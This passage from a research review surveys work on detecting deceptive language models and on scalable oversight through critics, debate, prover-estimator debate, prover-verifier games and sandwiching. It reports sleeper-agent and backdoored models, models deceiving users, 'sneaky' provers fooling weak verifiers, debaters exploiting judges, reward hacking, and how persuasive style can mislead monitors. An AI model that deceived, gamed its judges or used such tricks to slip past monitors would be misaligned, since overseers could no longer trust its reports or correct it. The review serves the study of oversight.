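This may be because the two models represent different things internally. A sleeper agent has to detect its trigger before it writes bad code, and a probe may pick up this switch. The other model had no trigger and may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong. In that case, even a well-built probe would have had nothing to find.

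Later work found a similar drop between other kinds of deception. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), cited in *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), found that detectors based on activations or token probabilities performed substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. The researchers deliberately induced both kinds of deception, so the study supports the general warning about transfer but doesn't repeat the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

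### Labelling deception when intent is uncertain

Researchers need to know which answers are deceptive before they can test a deception detector. A finished text seldom shows its author's intent, so Asad and colleagues gave their monitor, GPT-5 nano, the monitored model's written reasoning along with the question, the final answer and the response the benchmark lists as correct or honest. The monitor's instructions define deception as an attempt to create or preserve a materially false belief through an assertion, framing, concealment or omission.

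The monitor must identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and what evidence suggests that this was deliberate. It then works through three steps:

1. It compares the answer with the benchmark's response and considers ten innocent explanations. These include an ordinary mistake, openly harmful advice, clearly marked fiction, a harmless omission, and a deceptive plan that the model considered but rejected.
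2. It decides where any misleading content came from and whether the model adopted, opposed or merely described it.
3. It assigns one of four labels. Three of them cover deception that the model thought of itself, deception that its instructions or situation encouraged, and an answer that deliberately misrepresents the model's own reasoning. The fourth is "none", which the monitor must also use when the evidence is unclear.

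Under these rules, "A false statement is not automatically deceptive", because the model may have been wrong. True statements can be deceptive if the model deliberately selected or framed them to create a false impression. The rules also cover invented or faulty reasons for a correct answer, but only if the model gave them knowingly.

This can leave out misleading answers, such as the one about traffic cameras. The monitor should label that answer deceptive if the model's reasoning includes a plan to omit the crash figures for the forty junctions without cameras because they would weaken the case. If the reasoning never mentions those figures, the same answer gets the label "none", although it would mislead the council just as much.

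The method also depends on the written reasoning fairly reflecting how the model reached its answer. If a model misleads people without writing down a plan to do so, the monitor will often lack the evidence its instructions require.

### How well the labels held up

Asad and colleagues compared the monitor's labels with the majority view of student volunteers, leaving out answers that the students found unclear. The monitor flagged 88.9 per cent of the answers that the students considered deceptive, and the students considered 94.4 per cent of the flagged answers deceptive. The monitor left 88.6 per cent of the answers they considered non-deceptive unflagged.

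These figures imply that about two thirds of the answers in the comparison were deceptive. If only 10 per cent were deceptive and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 46 per cent of its flags would be correct. Leaving out the unclear cases also makes the agreement look higher than it would be in use.

In another check, three other models applied the same instructions to 600 answers, half of which the monitor had flagged. The researchers report how often the models agreed, and the table gives the shares flagged, calculated from those figures.

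| Judge | Share flagged | Agreement with the monitor | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (the monitor) | 50% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 47% | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 45% | 80.2% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 25% | 69.5% | 0.39 |

A researcher who used Gemini as the monitor would have found half as much deception in the same answers. But the figures imply that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged nearly everything that Gemini did. The judges seem to have agreed on the clearest cases and differed mainly in how much evidence it took for them to flag an answer. This difference makes rates of deception from different studies hard to compare, even when the studies use the same written definition. Asad and colleagues add that agreement between judges does not show that they are accurate, since nobody knows for certain which of these answers were deceptive.

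### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Asad and colleagues used these labels to test a simple detection method. After each answer, the model reported how likely the answer was to be correct (belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). When commitment is high and belief is low, the model is expressing confidence that its own estimate of correctness doesn't support.

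The models answered questions from DeceptionBench, which puts a model under conflicting pressures, and MASK, which tests whether a model states what it knows to be true. The table gives the average reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the models had no instructions to be persuasive or give false answers.

| Model and benchmark | Deceptive: belief | Deceptive: commitment | Other: belief | Other: commitment |
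|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

On average, commitment was higher than belief for deceptive answers and lower than belief for the others. Belief was the better indicator of deception. When the test included answers that the researchers had asked the models to make persuasive, low belief separated deceptive answers from others with an AUC-ROC of 88.4 and 86.4 per cent for Qwen, and 71.6 and 82.5 per cent for GLM. When the researchers showed a model the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation, it still gave deceptive answers much lower belief scores than other answers.

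These results partly follow from how the researchers labelled deception. They counted an answer as deceptive when a monitor found signs in the reasoning that the model knew the answer was misleading, and a model that writes that its answer is false will tend to report low belief in it. The scores may therefore overstate how well the method would detect deception that doesn't show in the reasoning.

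The method is also better suited to false answers than to half-truths. The belief question is whether the answer is factually correct, and a model could truthfully answer yes about the traffic cameras because every sentence is correct. It might be better to ask whether the answer would give the reader a false impression, but Asad and colleagues did not test this.

A model that believes its false answer will also pass. The researchers tested models that others had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name. In versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 trained on this cue, false answers had average belief scores of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen2.5 model, no measure of confidence separated false answers from correct ones much better than guessing, so the method, like the probe, worked on one kind of falsehood but failed on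 another.

### Persuasive style

A confident tone can make people more likely to follow a deceptive answer. Asad and colleagues showed readers pairs of deceptive answers to the same question without the models' reports. In 78 per cent of comparisons, readers said they would be more likely to follow the answer with the higher commitment score. The answers also differed in other ways, so tone may not explain all of this preference.

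Training can increase a model's commitment without increasing its belief. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which mentioned confidence or told the model to deceive. On questions where the model was deceptive both before and after training, the share of its deceptive answers with high commitment rose from 5 to 40 per cent for DeceptionBench and from 8 to 37 per cent for MASK, while its average belief hardly changed. Wen and colleagues also found that training made answers more convincing without making them more accurate, although they used a different method and measured people's judgements directly.

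There is less evidence on whether style sways models that act as judges. Asad and colleagues compared plain and persuasive versions of answers to the same questions, and the share their monitor flagged changed detectably in only two of 15 comparisons. Both changes occurred when Qwen was instructed to give a false answer. Adding an instruction to sound honest reduced the share flagged from 89.6 to 74.0 per cent on a set of ethical dilemmas and from 97.9 to 90.7 per cent on DeceptionBench.

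Asad and colleagues treat these as decreases in deception. But the monitor may instead have become less likely to label falsehoods as deceptive when they sounded honest. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the same monitor supplied the labels. Having people label the plain and persuasive answers would show which explanation is correct.

Unlike many monitors, this one could also compare each answer with the benchmark's own response and read the author's reasoning. A monitor without this information may rely more on style. For example, the reward models that Wen and colleagues used for the reading task scored arguments without access to the correct answer. Training against them produced arguments that were more persuasive but hardly more accurate, which suggests that the reward models rewarded persuasiveness itself.

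A developer can measure how style affects a monitor by writing the same argument in hesitant, plain, and authoritative, polished versions, keeping the facts, reasons and conclusion the same. If the monitor accepts the polished version of a flawed argument more often than the plain one, the difference is due to style. The set should also include sound arguments, because a monitor might reject good answers just because they are polished. The test should treat unearned confidence separately, because changing "might help" to "will certainly help" changes the claim itself, and a monitor that rejects only the second version may be correct.

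## Helping a judge who knows less than the models

A judge who can't check a monitor's report has to decide how far to trust it. True criticisms can help the judge avoid mistakes, but the judge may not be able to tell them from invented ones, which can turn a right decision into a wrong one.

Suppose a judge working alone assesses 70 of 100 answers correctly, a monitor assesses 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The monitor will be right on 24 of the 30 answers the judge gets wrong, and wrong on 14 of the 70 the judge gets right. A judge who always follows the monitor therefore gains 24 correct decisions and loses 14, ending with 80. A judge who could tell which of them was right whenever they disagreed would end with 94. Researchers have tried to get closer to 94 in several ways, all of which give the judge something easier to check than the whole answer.

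### One critic

In the simplest arrangement, one model writes an answer and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and the judge reads both and accepts or rejects the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. A stronger model wrote both the answer and the criticism, and a weaker one judged. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers without the critic's response.

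The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
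| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less when given a criticism. The paper concludes that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to verify. Neither condition held in those two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. It was also a weak test of invented criticism, because the critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong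 answers.

A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit. Letting the two models reply to each other changed at most 6 per cent of verdicts in the pairings that benefited and did not make the judge more accurate.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. The version that most experiments use has three steps:

1. Two equally capable models each receive one of two possible answers to defend.
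2. In each round, both write an argument after reading the earlier rounds.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose in a debate, because the opponent will point out whatever a single adviser would leave out. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions one model that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

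Early experiments used people in every role. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described judges who answered questions about a story they could not read, while student debaters quoted from it. After months of practice, the judges were right about 84 per cent of the time, about 10 percentage points more than with consultancy. They were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7 per cent of questions.

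*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the debaters with GPT-4 Turbo. The judges, either people or GPT-4 Turbo, could not see the stories, which were about 7,000 tokens long. A tool checked whether each quotation was genuine.

| Help given to the judge | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
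| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. The model judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants, who improved most at defending wrong answers and had no opponent to rebut them.

These judges lacked a text, which is easier to supply than expertise. A debater could settle a point by quoting the right sentence, and human judges erred most often because the honest debater had quoted badly. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up another story.

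### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate again beat consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so the more important comparison is with a judge who answers unaided. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly as a judge, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge less accurate.

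When a single consultant argued for the answer the model would have chosen itself, judges tended to accept it whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued against that answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones. On the text-only tasks the model chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, so a one-point drop in judges' accuracy when the model was right cancelled a gain of about five points when it was wrong. This helps explain why debate did not raise overall accuracy on those tasks, even though it exposed more mistakes.

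Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned a consultant.

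The rise of 16 points probably overstates the effect, because the debate group happened to start unusually low. The percentages match a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. Two other groups, apparently of 127 and 105 people, also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. That is better evidence that debate helps people, but the consultancy group had only about 80 members, so debate's lead over consultancy could still be due to chance.

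Models that judged the same debates gave mixed results:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. These models also knew far more than the human participants at the start, so they had less to gain. When the researchers prompted the models to hold a false belief in half the runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9. Those gains are similar to the human participants' gain, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

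With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate preserved true beliefs but did not correct false ones. When its prompt contained a true belief, its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent after consultancy, where the argument is one-sided, but rose from 91 to 93 per cent after debate. When the belief was false, its accuracy rose from 11 to 21 per cent after consultancy but fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debate.

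Adding more judges improved accuracy only in some arrangements. When people judged a debate, weighting their votes by confidence gave the right answer 65.3 per cent of the time, the best result for any arrangement. Having them discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the group's accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Copies in the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for copies in the majority.

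### Flaws that neither debater can find

An argument may be too long for a judge to read, so in recursive debate, a debater splits a claim into smaller ones and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a point the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the programmer traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

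Debate fails if the dishonest side builds an argument whose flaw neither side can find. For example, it might split a false claim into 100 difficult subclaims, 99 of them true. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but have only a 1 per cent chance of picking the false subclaim. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen in experiments with human debaters.

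Prover-estimator debate changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can answer.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the simplified example, it could give each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 99 per cent. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent, which is too low to support the conclusion. A prover who doesn't know which subclaim is false can't show that any of the estimates is badly wrong.

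Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing effort. But the same tactic would defeat a sound argument with 100 essential steps. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. In the code example, the prover might supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one matters little. The method will reject some correct answers for which no stable argument exists.

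The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that people answer the small questions at the end correctly. An earlier version defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

### Solutions written for a weaker verifier

Debate leaves the original answer as it is. A prover–verifier game trains the model to write answers that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems:

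1. They trained a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They trained a much larger prover against it. A prompt told the prover to be either "helpful", which meant writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or "sneaky", which meant writing wrong ones that it accepts.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models and repeated the process.

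If a solution scored above average, the prover gained the amount above average when the solution suited the prover's role and lost that amount otherwise. If it scored below average, the prover lost one point either way. The sneaky prover therefore kept giving the verifier examples of the verifier's own mistakes. Wen and colleagues trained against fixed rewards, which were not updated after rewarding wrong answers.

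Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's later solutions more quickly and accurately. Its final solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved even more problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. The researchers call the accuracy given up for clarity a "legibility tax". Contractors also seemed to find the sneaky prover's later errors harder to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

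Training worked when the verifier was far weaker than the prover, with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of its computing power. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool.

The method needs problems with known answers, because both models learn from whether each solution is correct. The contractors were also short of time rather than knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that a prover could make an argument in advanced physics clear to someone who has never studied the subject.

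### Right decisions and real flaws

Nearly all these experiments score only the judge's decision, not whether the judge found the real flaw. This matters most when judges' accuracy falls on harder questions. The models may still be making sound arguments that judges increasingly fail to follow, in which case clearer writing or better-trained judges could help. Or the models may increasingly be winning with plausible but unsound arguments, in which case training them on the judge's decisions would reward dishonesty.

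Recchia and colleagues suggest using annotated flaws to distinguish between these explanations. A researcher gives a critic or a pair of debaters a solution with a flaw that experts have already described, then records the models' objections and the judge's decision. In the invented results below, judges reject 65 of 100 flawed solutions in both cases.

| | Judges fail to follow sound arguments | Models rely on specious arguments |
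|---|---|---|
| Critic names the real flaw, judge rejects the solution | 60 | 35 |
| Critic names the real flaw, judge accepts the solution | 30 | 5 |
| Critic names a false flaw, judge rejects the solution | 5 | 30 |
| Critic names a false flaw, judge accepts the solution | 5 | 30 |

In the left column, the critic usually finds the flaw, but the judge often fails to see that the critic is right. In the right column, nearly half of the correct rejections rest on an invented flaw. The researcher should run the same test on solutions that experts have verified, where any serious objection is probably false, and count how often these objections lead the judge to reject a sound solution.

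The same records would help with prover–verifier games. If people find a helpful prover's solutions harder to judge as problems get harder, the annotations could show whether its reasoning has become difficult to follow or plausible but wrong. Recchia and colleagues did not run debates or train provers.

### Weak models in place of people

Researchers can't yet test oversight on a system that outperforms every expert, because no one could grade the results. Instead, they use a weak model in place of the human judge and a moderately capable model in place of the system being overseen, and get the correct answers from experts or an even stronger model. This is a form of *sandwiching*, proposed by Ajeya Cotra, in which the overseen model is more capable than the judge but less capable than the experts.

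On GPQA Diamond Plus, for example, o3-mini identified far more of the errors that experts had recorded than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o could therefore act as the judge and o3-mini as the critic or debater, with the experts' notes as the answer key. If the arrangement works, GPT-4o should identify more errors than it did alone, without rejecting more sound solutions.

Such tests can be run often enough to compare many arrangements. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to models, whereas Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of paid work to collect their human judgements. The tests are also good at exposing failures. If an arrangement doesn't help a weak judge on questions with known answers, there is little reason to expect it to help when the answers are unknown.

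Success is harder to interpret, because a weak model is not a reliable substitute for a person. In the story experiments, people and models both did best with debate, but in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, some models became less accurate after debates that helped people. The debaters may also have argued poorly for false answers, because their developers had trained most of them to tell the truth. This could make debate look safer than it would be with a deceptive model.

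Most of the experiments also used models that had already been trained, whereas Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way of training them. A model that has practised against a judge thousands of times may find weaknesses in the judge that a prompted model doesn't. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that trained debaters. In one, by Wells and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

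The gap between judge and debater may also matter. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate did best, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. Bowman raised two further doubts that researchers can't settle by using weak models. For some questions, even the simplest correct argument may be too complicated for any person to follow. People may also have blind spots that no amount of practice removes, and finding these requires training human judges on questions with known answers and then testing them on much harder ones.
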